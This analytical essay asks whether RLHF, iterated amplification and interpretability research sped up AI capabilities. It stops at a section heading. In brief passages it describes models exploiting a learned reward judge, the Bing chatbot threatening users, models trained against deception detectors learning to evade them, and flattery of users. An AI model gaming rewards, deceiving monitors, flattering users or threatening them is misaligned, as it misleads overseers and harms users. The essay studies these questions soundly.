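Few alignment methods have spread as far as RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind popularised the modern version in 2017. By 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using it to train their chatbots, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). There is little doubt that RLHF sped up AI capabilities, but people disagree about how much. Estimates range from a few days of extra AI progress to sixteen weeks.

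### How RLHF works

Judging an answer is often easier than writing a good one or defining what makes one good. RLHF makes use of this. People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the main model is then trained to score well with the second one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

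The team hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to a range of prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, involves no reinforcement learning. Much of the argument about RLHF is over how far a company could have got with supervised fine-tuning alone.

Next, the model produced between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

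Next, the team trained a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts it to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher number than the other. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer y_w. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The team averaged the loss over all pairs of answers to a prompt.

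In the last step, the main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these answers, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a great deal of training. But the reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well and are bad. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

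reward = r(x, y) − β log( π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )

The two π terms are the probabilities that the new model and the supervised model give to the answer y. The penalty grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that the supervised model would rarely give, and β sets the penalty's weight.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The idea of using human reactions as a reward predates the 2017 paper. Casper and colleagues trace it to economists who infer what people want from what they choose, and cite machine learning research from the 2000s that used it. The 2017 work applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, who led that work, wanted to move on to language, but an early prototype that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.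 A follow-up on summarising text made the method look ready for commercial use, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and the InstructGPT paper appeared in March 2022.

The InstructGPT paper's main result was that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only what is in the supplied text.

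These figures combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also compared the finished model with one that had only the supervised stage, and contractors preferred the finished model about 73% of the time. So supervised fine-tuning accounted for part of the gain, and reinforcement learning added a clear improvement. But a win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answers were, or what a customer would pay for the difference.

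RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team called such losses an "alignment tax" and recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pre-training into the last step. RLHF had made the model far more useful but slightly weaker by the measures of capability that researchers used at the time.

The training also took little computation. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 units, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, improving the alignment of existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones. That finding would have given other companies a clear commercial reason to copy the method in 2022.

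OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. According to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023), some estimates put it at 100 million users by January, which would have made it the fastest-growing internet service ever. Microsoft agreed to a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and began building the technology into Bing and Office.

### What people had predicted

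Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in early 2023 that he had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. This warning fits what happened best, but he was recalling it after ChatGPT's success. Most of the arguments he described took place in conversation, though he said that some were online and that he might be misremembering the details. If the online comments are still up, they would show what he predicted and how confident he was.

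Some dated text from before November 2022 exists, but it contains a different prediction. Hendrycks's guide for safety researchers warned in June 2022 that preference training can raise general capability. InstructGPT's results had been public for three months, so the warning partly described what had already happened. A companion forum post from the same year also addressed the commercial route, noting that companies are more likely to deploy systems they regard as safe. It called this a very small effect compared with working on capabilities directly. Hendrycks, who had warned most clearly in print about preference training, therefore expected little harm from the route that Habryka thinks mattered most.

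The general worry was already familiar by mid-2022, when a participant in a forum discussion mentioned critics who thought RLHF was bringing dangerous capabilities closer, and asked why safety-minded people worked on it. Someone replied that other alignment methods, such as debate, needed human feedback to work first, and that using it was a better habit for companies than relying on automatic rewards. Another participant tried out the argument that safety researchers should leave RLHF to capabilities researchers, who would have to develop it anyway to sell their products. This amounts to a prediction that RLHF would be commercially important and would be developed even without safety researchers.

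Critch and Krueger's list from 2020 doesn't help here, since their worry about preference learning was manipulation.

A general warning appeared in print, and a much more specific one is reported from memory. Habryka was right that RLHF would help companies sell AI. It's less clear that the sales sped up AI progress much.

### Ten billion dollars, in weeks

Habryka and Christiano argued about how much RLHF had sped up AI in early 2023, in the comments under Christiano's defence of his RLHF work. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

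Christiano thought this was far too high. He argued that if other influences on AI investment, such as the existence of OpenAI, the invention of the transformer, the release of GPT-3 and Microsoft's willingness to invest, each got credit on this scale, the total would be many times the real variation. He later corrected his mathematics, because the effects of independent causes partly cancel out. A hundred such causes, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, would together produce a typical variation of only $100 billion.

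They turned out to have different totals in mind. Habryka was counting all AI spending by companies of any size, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. He thought investment might vary by about half from year to year, and that new products explained about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of the amount explained by new products, which he considered reasonable for the most successful AI product of its time.

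On this definition, Christiano was willing to accept the figure. Ten billion dollars is 2% of $500 billion and 5% of $200 billion. He guessed that raising total investment by that much would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated a speedup of eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the extra money would go to companies aiming directly at general AI, so each dollar would speed it up three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

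The simple calculation in the table shows which assumptions matter. It assumes that progress is proportional to spending, so spending 2% more for a year adds 2% of a year's progress. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| $10 billion extra for one year, out of $200–500 billion | 1.0 to 2.6 weeks |
| The money is 3 to 5 times as effective as average | 3.1 to 13 weeks |
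| A rival's chatbot would have set off the same boom four months later | 1.0 to 4.3 weeks |
| RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT | 0.5 to 2.2 weeks |

Without Habryka's multiplier, the last row would be one to three days. If the extra spending lasted three years and no rival would otherwise have started it, every figure in the first two rows would triple. Diminishing returns would lower all of those figures, because a company that suddenly has more money can't immediately find more skilled people or chips.

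The multiplier and the length of the boom, both of which are guesses, therefore matter more than the difference between $200 billion and $500 billion. The calculation also assumes that ChatGPT added to a race already under way. If it instead started a race that would otherwise have begun years later, the effect would be much larger, and $10 billion would be the wrong starting figure. Habryka worried about this too, and about the number of companies taking part. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading laboratories at the time, and thought their involvement would make AI harder to regulate. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden advances might alarm the public into supporting regulation.

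### How much of ChatGPT was RLHF

Habryka overstated RLHF's role when he described it as roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OpenAI had considerably improved the underlying model by then, and ChatGPT was a free web page where anyone could type a question, while GPT-3 was mainly a service for developers. Christiano thought that these changes, together with the public's failure to notice earlier progress, explained most of the excitement about ChatGPT. He thought it would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it by supervised learning on good conversations.

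OpenAI offered developers two models that came closest to a direct test. It had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which 003 was only modestly better. Another participant, who had tried 002 several times, found ChatGPT much better at dialogue from the day of its release.

This comparison has several problems. OpenAI may have used different data for the two models, and commenters pointed out that it could have improved 003 in other ways. The supervised model, 002, also benefited considerably from human feedback, because OpenAI had trained it on outputs that reviewers rated highly. The comparison therefore isolates the reinforcement learning step and misses what the ratings had already contributed to 002. 003 also came out only days before ChatGPT, so the timing of the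 boom can't show whether the improved training or the free chat page caused it.

Average quality may also be the wrong measure, because a company launching a chatbot worries about its worst answers, which journalists will print. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that a small difference between two models on ordinary tests is weak evidence of how they will handle users who are trying to make them misbehave.

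Microsoft's release of its Bing chatbot in February 2023 looked like a test of this. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened users. Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that the next best method didn't produce a product a company could sell, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone wouldn't fix the chatbot.

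Christiano agreed that Microsoft had probably trained Sydney badly, but thought good supervised training would have done much better. Sydney often repeated itself, a fault he hadn't seen even in text-davinci-002 or Google's language model LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF. Simple errors in supervised training can do a lot of damage. *Sam Marks's Shortform* describes a customer service model from 2021 whose developer had accidentally trained it to imitate the customers as well as the staff. During a demonstration to a potential client, it repeated a sexual remark that a user had once typed.

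Sydney is weak evidence for Habryka's view, because the account of how it was trained is an outsider's guess and there was no well-trained supervised version to compare it with. The InstructGPT experiment is better evidence because it held the underlying model fixed. People preferred the version with reinforcement learning nearly three times out of four, which counts against Christiano's remark that imitation works nearly as well. But the contractors were choosing between individual answers, and nobody knows whether ChatGPT needed that extra quality to attract its first 100 million users. Habryka gave RLHF half the credit, which seems towards the upper end of what this evidence supports.

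### Who else would have built it

Habryka argued that the development of RLHF was not inevitable. He said that in the well over two years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But this is weak support for Christiano's side, because Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and worked on Sparrow. All three early efforts involved people from the same small circle of safety researchers.

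Christiano's main example was John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT. Manke, who interviewed Schulman for the University of California, Berkeley, also says he led the reinforcement learning team that developed it. Schulman had devised PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in InstructGPT, and Christiano was confident that he would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided the work if somebody had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. In *John Schulman*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said that this stage of training is about producing outputs people will like and find useful, which is how one would expect either a safety researcher or a product manager to describe the goal.

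Researchers outside AI safety had also experimented with human feedback on language. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier projects that used it as a reward in dialogue, translation and other tasks, some of them from before OpenAI's first language project. None led to a successful general chatbot, but the models were much weaker then. These projects make it more likely that somebody would have tried the method on GPT-3 or its successors within a few years, whatever alignment researchers did.

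Later statements suggest that a rival chatbot was closer to release than the public knew. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company held it back for fear of starting an arms race, according to NDTV. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that Google had also been working on a chatbot and in a different world would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*.

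If Pichai is right, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by months at most, as in the third row of the table, though he has a reason to make Google's delay look short. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, would have been another likely trigger. Pichai also said that Google's chatbot still had many issues and that people wouldn't have accepted it from Google in that state. Bad behaviour was stopping one of the world's richest companies from releasing a product, which is what Habryka meant by an obstacle to selling AI. Google later used RLHF for Bard, but Pichai's estimate of a few months doesn't show how long it would have taken to find a remedy without OpenAI's published work.

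Christiano conceded that RLHF had given later alignment work a less useful head start than he hoped. Most of the methods meant to build on RLHF, including debate, didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size. They needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they became interesting. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact.

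### A larger leak than ChatGPT

The discussion so far begins in 2022, but RLHF may have influenced AI earlier by giving OpenAI a reason to build large language models. Irving's team needed infrastructure for training and running them, and built it while colleagues were developing GPT-2. In a later conversation, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, recalled that Amodei's safety team at OpenAI had researched making models larger, partly because forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Amodei agreed. A forum commenter had heard from an OpenAI employee that the company scaled up language models partly so that it could apply RLHF to them, and thought the conversation confirmed this.

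This could matter far more than a few weeks of extra investment in 2023. Christiano treats the safety community's part in training large language models as separate from RLHF. If wanting to do RLHF was one of the motives for training them, the two are harder to separate, and some but not all of the credit or blame for GPT-2 and GPT-3 belongs to the alignment agenda. OpenAI had other reasons to build bigger models, and Alec Radford had introduced the GPT approach there without any connection to alignment.

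Some time after his original post, Christiano added an estimate of his personal effect, which he calls a wild guess. He estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought this probably put him among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI, but not the top ten. His estimate covers only his own work, so it doesn't measure the effect of the whole agenda.

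### What RLHF contributes now

By 2023 some safety researchers thought RLHF's contribution to capabilities had become more prominent than its contribution to safety. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about the survey by Casper and colleagues, calls this "capabilities capture". The survey lists many problems that RLHF had not fixed in released models, including invented facts and flattery of the user.

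RLHF's share of a current model's value is harder to estimate than it was for InstructGPT. The training that follows pre-training now matters more, but not all of the gains come from RLHF. This stage also includes RLVR, whose automatic checks produced much of the progress in mathematics and programming. RLHF still matters because a model that can solve a hard problem also has to understand what the user wants and explain the answer. Because the companies are secretive, outsiders can't tell how much worse a leading model would be without training on human preferences.

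A developer could find out by training one base model in two ways at equal cost, once with the best supervised method available and once with RLHF. Users, including people determined to make the models misbehave, would then try both without knowing which was which. If the supervised version kept as many customers and caused no more scandals, Christiano would be right that other methods could have served the same purpose. Ouyang and colleagues carried out part of this experiment in 2022, but they had contractors rather than customers judge the models.

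Such an experiment would show how much value RLHF adds to a product today. Working out how much time it saved in 2022 would require internal company records from that year. Google's records could show what was wrong with its chatbot, whether the company was already using human feedback, and when it expected to launch the chatbot. Microsoft's could show how much the company was already planning to invest in OpenAI before outsiders had used ChatGPT.

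## Iterated amplification: did reasoning models grow from it?

RLHF works only where people can judge a model's answers. Christiano also wanted a way to train models on tasks too big or difficult for people to judge, such as managing the security of a large computer network. He proposed iterated amplification, in which a person does a hard task with help from several copies of a model, and a new model learns to produce the team's answers on its own. The new model then helps the person with harder tasks, and the cycle repeats.

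In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Reasoning models like this learn from their own successful attempts, in a cycle much like Christiano's iterated amplification. The public evidence suggests that their developers got the idea mostly from programs that play board games. The origin matters because, if the idea came from Christiano, alignment research supplied one of the most valuable capability methods of the decade.

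### Two similar loops

One round of iterated amplification is

M(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(M(n)))

M(n) is the model after n rounds. Amplify gives it extra help or thinking time, which makes its answers better but slower. Distill trains a model to give the better answers directly.

In one of Christiano's examples, a model can't say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. The model answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Training would then teach a new model to give that answer immediately.

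Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, describes each round as a gain followed by a loss. Amplification raises the model's ability from X to X + a. Distillation then lowers it by d, because the new model copies the team imperfectly. A round is worthwhile only if a is larger than d.

Expert iteration has the same two steps, but a search algorithm takes the person's place. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind published in 2017. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to guide 1,600 steps of search through possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen, which made the next search stronger. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano called the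 program a proof of concept for his alignment strategy.

The important difference between the two loops is how they distinguish good results from bad ones. The rules of Go decide who won even if both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero always had a reliable signal to learn from. No such rule exists for a question like which transport system a city should build. In iterated amplification, the only standard is the person's judgement about which smaller questions to ask and how to combine the answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says that expert iteration "reinforces an existing training signal", while amplification "builds up a training signal from scratch".

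Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, distinguished a Go program's skill at reaching positions it rates as good from the accuracy of those ratings. A program might be very skilled at reaching positions that it wrongly rates as good, which would make it capable but misaligned. AlphaGo Zero's search improves both skill and accuracy, because it corrects the ratings as it looks further ahead. Mennen thought the human overseer should play this correcting role in iterated amplification. A company with a reliable automatic score has less need of the overseer and can use the amplification loop just to increase skill.

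### What a checker is worth

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a math problem each time it tries. The chance that eight independent tries all fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. If a computer can check the answers, the developer can keep the correct attempts and train the model on them. Eight tries at each of 1,000 such problems would produce about 2,400 correct solutions, covering about 940 of the problems. If training raises the success rate to 50%, eight tries will include a correct answer 99.6% of the time, and the developer can move on to harder problems.

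The amplification here is just repeated guessing, so it helps little with problems far beyond the model's ability. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight tries produce at least one correct answer only about 8% of the time.

Without a checker, the developer has just as many correct attempts but doesn't know which they are. An attempt chosen at random is right 30% of the time, which is no improvement. Choosing the most common answer works well if the wrong attempts all differ from one another. But if they all make the same mistake, the correct answer wins the vote only about 13% of the time, even with a coin toss to settle ties, and training on the winning answers would make the model worse.

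Voting can work in practice. In October 2022 Google researchers had a language model answer each question many times, then trained it on the reasoning that led to its most common answer. Its score on a test of school mathematics rose from 74% to 82% without it being shown which answers were correct. Some readers on an AI safety forum noticed the resemblance to iterated amplification.

Christiano's own solution was to divide the problem into parts that the model could handle. But small errors can add up. If a task has 20 essential parts and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole answer is right only 36% of the time. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) describes a remedy called reliability amplification, which combines the answers of several copies of the model. If three copies answer each part and the majority wins, the success rate for the whole task rises to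 86%. This assumes that the copies make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same model.

### The 2018 experiments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the loop on five small tasks that a computer can solve exactly. One was to find the distance between two points in a 64-point network. Another was to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 repeats of the same shuffle.

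The team withheld the correct answers from the model during training. It used a hand-written program, instead of a person, to divide each question into easier ones. For instance, a question about 64 shuffles can become two questions about 32. At first the model answered at random, so the program could settle only the questions that needed no help from the model. The model learned those answers, which let the program settle slightly harder questions, and the process repeated. A second network learned to imitate how the program divided questions, so the team didn't have to run the program every time. This would save a great deal of work if a real person were dividing the questions.

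The model learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

So the loop could work without a reward, at least on problems that divide neatly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments couldn't show whether people can divide real problems this way, since no people took part. The experiments also gave companies nothing to use, because ordinary training already handled all five tasks. In 2021 an OpenAI team that included Christiano tried a related idea on language. A version of GPT-3 summarised sections of a book and then summarised the summaries, and people judged its work at each level.

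The 2018 paper gives two reasons for extending training to tasks that people can't judge: AI systems could do new tasks, and they would be less likely to pursue a poor substitute for what people want. The team openly presented the first, a commercially appealing gain in capabilities, as a benefit.

### No clear warning before 2022

Nobody seems to have warned in print before 2022 that iterated amplification would give AI companies a way to build stronger models, though the proposal had plenty of critics. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that he couldn't see how to fill in the scheme's details so that it would work. Zhu's FAQ answers dozens of questions, including whether the agenda might lead to a world dictatorship, but none about speeding up AI. Nguyen's list of possible failures includes a system that is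 better at designing weapons than at keeping the peace, but not people using the method to build stronger models.

Funders don't appear to have raised it publicly either. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, recommended a $525,000 grant to Ought, a new non-profit that planned to study amplification. Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant mentions no risk related to capabilities.

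Many critics expected the method to be too weak to compete. One commenter on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post considered amplification perhaps the most promising route to powerful, aligned AI, but gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI could use a safe version of it to build general AI in less than ten times as long as it would otherwise need. Anyone who expected amplification to be that slow had little reason to worry that companies would copy it.

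Several people pointed out the resemblance to game-playing programs. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential summary of the proposal in 2018, called it notably similar to expert iteration and to AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had already used to win games. She made the comparison to explain how the method worked, and didn't predict that companies would learn anything from it.

Critch and Krueger came closest to a warning in 2020. One of their research directions concerned hierarchies of AI systems with people supervising at every level. They called these "a clear avenue for general AI capabilities advancements" and worried that institutions would leave out the people to save time. The structure is similar to amplification, and companies later trained models in loops with no people. However, they were describing systems that report to one another while they work, which doesn't fit a single model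 learning to reason very well. They discussed Christiano's ideas separately, under AI-assisted deliberation, where the side effects they listed were misleading advice and a loss of trust between people.

Even if reasoning models did come from iterated amplification, this case can't show whether anyone foresaw it, because the public record contains no specific warning. People may have voiced the worry in private, as Habryka says he did about RLHF, but publicly available evidence can only address whether the agenda contributed to capabilities.

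### From board games to o1

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced expert iteration in May 2017 with a program that played the board game Hex. They called their paper *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book about quick intuition and slow deliberation. The AlphaGo Zero paper followed in October.

Christiano had described capability amplification on his blog a year earlier, so the dates alone don't rule out his influence. But his post was theoretical, and he recommended the topic more to philosophically minded researchers than to machine learning researchers. When Nguyen's draft credited the agenda with arguing that repeated amplification and distillation could be very powerful, Christiano commented that he hadn't added much on that point because other people "already had this covered". Nguyen published the comment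 in August 2020, four years before o1, when nobody was blaming Christiano for reasoning models.

Researchers began applying expert iteration to language models in early 2022. In February OpenAI researchers used it to train a model to prove theorems, with a computer checking each proof. In March Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google published STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Their model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and they trained it on the reasoning that had led to correct answers. When it got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and had it try to write reasoning that led there. They named expert iteration as an inspiration.

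STaR does have a personal connection to the alignment agenda through Noah Goodman, one of its four authors. He was affiliated with Ought, according to Open Philanthropy's page about the 2018 grant. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had worked in Goodman's research group at Stanford. Goodman therefore probably knew about amplification, which may have made STaR a more natural idea to him. Amplification could have influenced STaR in this way, but AlphaGo Zero was famous by then and the STaR team had a published method to adapt.

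OpenAI has revealed little about how it trained o1. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post, relays the company's explanation that most of the improvement in the o1 series came from longer reasoning, and that reinforcement learning also made the reasoning better. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, had previously built poker programs that searched before they acted. When he joined OpenAI in 2023, he said he wanted to make methods from games truly general. This is consistent with o1's methods having come from games research. But Christiano and Amodei had developed iterated amplification at OpenAI, and colleagues who stayed after they left could have drawn on it without saying so.

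The Chinese company DeepSeek was much more open about R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. For an early version called R1-Zero, the team used reinforcement learning to train a base model on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. It rewarded only correct answers and the use of a simple format. The model's score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. The team had also tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but abandoned it.

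DeepSeek decided against using a neural network to judge R1-Zero's answers because a model can learn to exploit such a judge during long training. Christiano was worried about the same weakness when he proposed amplification, which would combine a person and several models into a more trustworthy judge. DeepSeek instead used problems whose answers can be checked without judgement.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, had named this kind of training RLVR in November 2024 and presented it as a simplified relative of methods such as STaR. In 2025 and 2026 it became a standard part of training leading models. Its known predecessors are therefore STaR and expert iteration, and developers could have developed it from those methods without Christiano's proposal.

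### What RLVR and amplification still share

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in discussions of AI safety, has suggested that language models reason too poorly for iterated amplification to make them arbitrarily capable. He thinks this may be why companies mainly improve them through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). He wondered whether the problem was with the models, with human reasoning or with reasoning itself.

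One person replied that thinking can't make up for missing evidence, and that getting evidence from the world often takes far less effort than working something out. This helps explain why a checker is so valuable. A team of models could discuss code for hours and still miss a bug that running the program would reveal at once.

The same person thought amplification hadn't failed completely, because a core part of RLVR is to let a model take a long time over something and then train it to do the same thing faster. This is true in one sense, because the training distills the results of a slow process into the model. A model that needed eight attempts to solve a problem may solve it on the first attempt after training.

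In another sense, reasoning models have moved in the opposite direction from Christiano's proposal. He wanted the distilled model to answer without the team, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to suggest good moves without the search. R1-Zero instead learned to write longer reasoning as its training went on. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's results to compare more reinforcement learning with more computation at the time of answering. Matching the gain from 100 times as much computation for answering typically took 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. Much of these models' strength therefore comes from the slow thinking itself, which distillation was supposed to replace.

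### Deep Cogito

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco start-up, says it uses Christiano's method. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five models, with between 3 billion and 70 billion weights, trained through "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", which the company calls an alignment strategy and a path to general superintelligence. In each round, a model uses extra computation to find better answers, and training then builds the improvement into its weights.

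Deep Cogito reported that each model beat the best open models of the same size on most standard tests. The largest also beat Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 109 billion weights. A small team did the work in about 75 days.

These are the company's own comparisons, and the team had a considerable head start because it built on base models from Meta and Alibaba. Deep Cogito also says its models are better at using software tools mostly because the Llama models weren't properly trained to do so. The results don't show how much of the remaining gain came from the loop, since the announcement doesn't compare it with another training method applied to the same base models and data.

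The method is also less distinctive than its name suggests. Deep Cogito explains in a footnote that amplification involves techniques like writing out reasoning, verifying answers and sampling several responses, all of which other developers use. The announcement doesn't mention a person dividing up questions or report any tests of whether the models are safer. Deep Cogito calls the method an alignment strategy because the overseer's intelligence doesn't limit the model, but that is an advantage in capability. Christiano, by contrast, expected amplification to keep a model aligned because human judgement would guide every round.

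Deep Cogito says its method works on all kinds of task, including those without checkable answers. If so, the company has some way of recognising a better answer without a checker. That is the problem Christiano set out to solve, so solving it would bring the method closer to his original proposal. The announcement doesn't explain how the method recognises better answers.

Deep Cogito is still the clearest case of this agenda contributing to capabilities work, because the company credits the agenda by name for a commercial product. Its models probably made very little difference to the pace of AI, because they came out after both o1 and R1, and bigger companies were already using similar techniques under other names.

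The name now makes the agenda look more influential than it was. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, also by Ord, uses "iterated distillation and amplification" to describe a way AI might repeatedly improve itself. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, uses the term similarly and cites the 2018 experiments. One reader objected that the scenario presented those experiments as an early success in self-improvement for general intelligence, although they covered only five narrow tasks.

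### The verdict, and what could change it

A prediction in 2018 that companies would build much stronger models by repeatedly amplifying and distilling them would have come true, but not because of the iterated amplification agenda. Expert iteration already had the components that companies later used, and its success at Go gave them a strong reason to try it on language. The agenda therefore probably had almost no counterfactual effect on the arrival of reasoning models.

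OpenAI's internal records are the evidence most likely to overturn this conclusion. Research proposals from the years before o1 would show whether its developers were building on amplification, AlphaGo Zero or both. Even if they had amplification in mind, DeepSeek's success with such a simple method suggests they didn't need it.

Iterated amplification could still contribute more to capabilities through tasks that computers can't check, such as planning a legal case or choosing which experiment to run. Companies would like to train models on these tasks too, and already have models criticise other models' work. If a developer finds that dividing such tasks between people and models provides a reliable reward for training, and traces the idea to Christiano's proposal, the agenda will have contributed something that expert iteration couldn't.

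## Interpretability: did understanding networks help build stronger ones?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. It mostly yields explanations, so it can speed up AI only if engineers use an explanation to build a better model. They have done this at least once. In 2022 a finding about how language models continue patterns helped a Stanford team design a new kind of network, though it is much less certain that the team needed the finding. Several companies have since released models with related designs.

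### The warnings and a challenge

In the spring of 2023, Soares published *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported the field but asked researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance the most capable models. He guessed that they weren't yet close to such findings. But if they ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, he expected them to come across serious capability gains first, consistent with his general view of alignment research. He also thought that open publication of ordinary capabilities research was a much bigger problem.

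Hobbhahn and Chan argued for selective publishing in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (21 April 2023), and two of their points became important later. They thought that methods for detecting things inside a network, such as probes, were less risky than basic insights because such methods rarely lead to new designs or training methods. They also worried that if researchers built good tools for detecting deception, companies might train models against those tools, and the models would learn to evade detection without becoming honest.

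In October 2024 a forum essay compared interpretability to the American space programme. It suggested that NASA got much of its money because rockets were also useful for missiles, and that interpretability might likewise have come to dominate alignment research because companies can profit from it. Commenters disputed both claims. One said that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets. Others thought interpretability was popular because it offers well-defined projects and quick results, which most alignment research doesn't.

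All of these warnings came after the Stanford team's design of December 2022. Critch and Krueger gave an earlier warning in 2020, but they were worried about tools that would let engineers build much more complex systems, while the Stanford team wanted a system that needed less computation.

Hendrycks challenged people to name a major advance that came from interpretability. The advance had to be in the best models, and the research had to have decisively influenced it. Someone answered with Hyena, a successor to the Stanford design, and added that it would count if it delivered what its paper promised. Judging that answer requires knowing what the interpretability researchers found and how the engineers used it.

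### Induction heads

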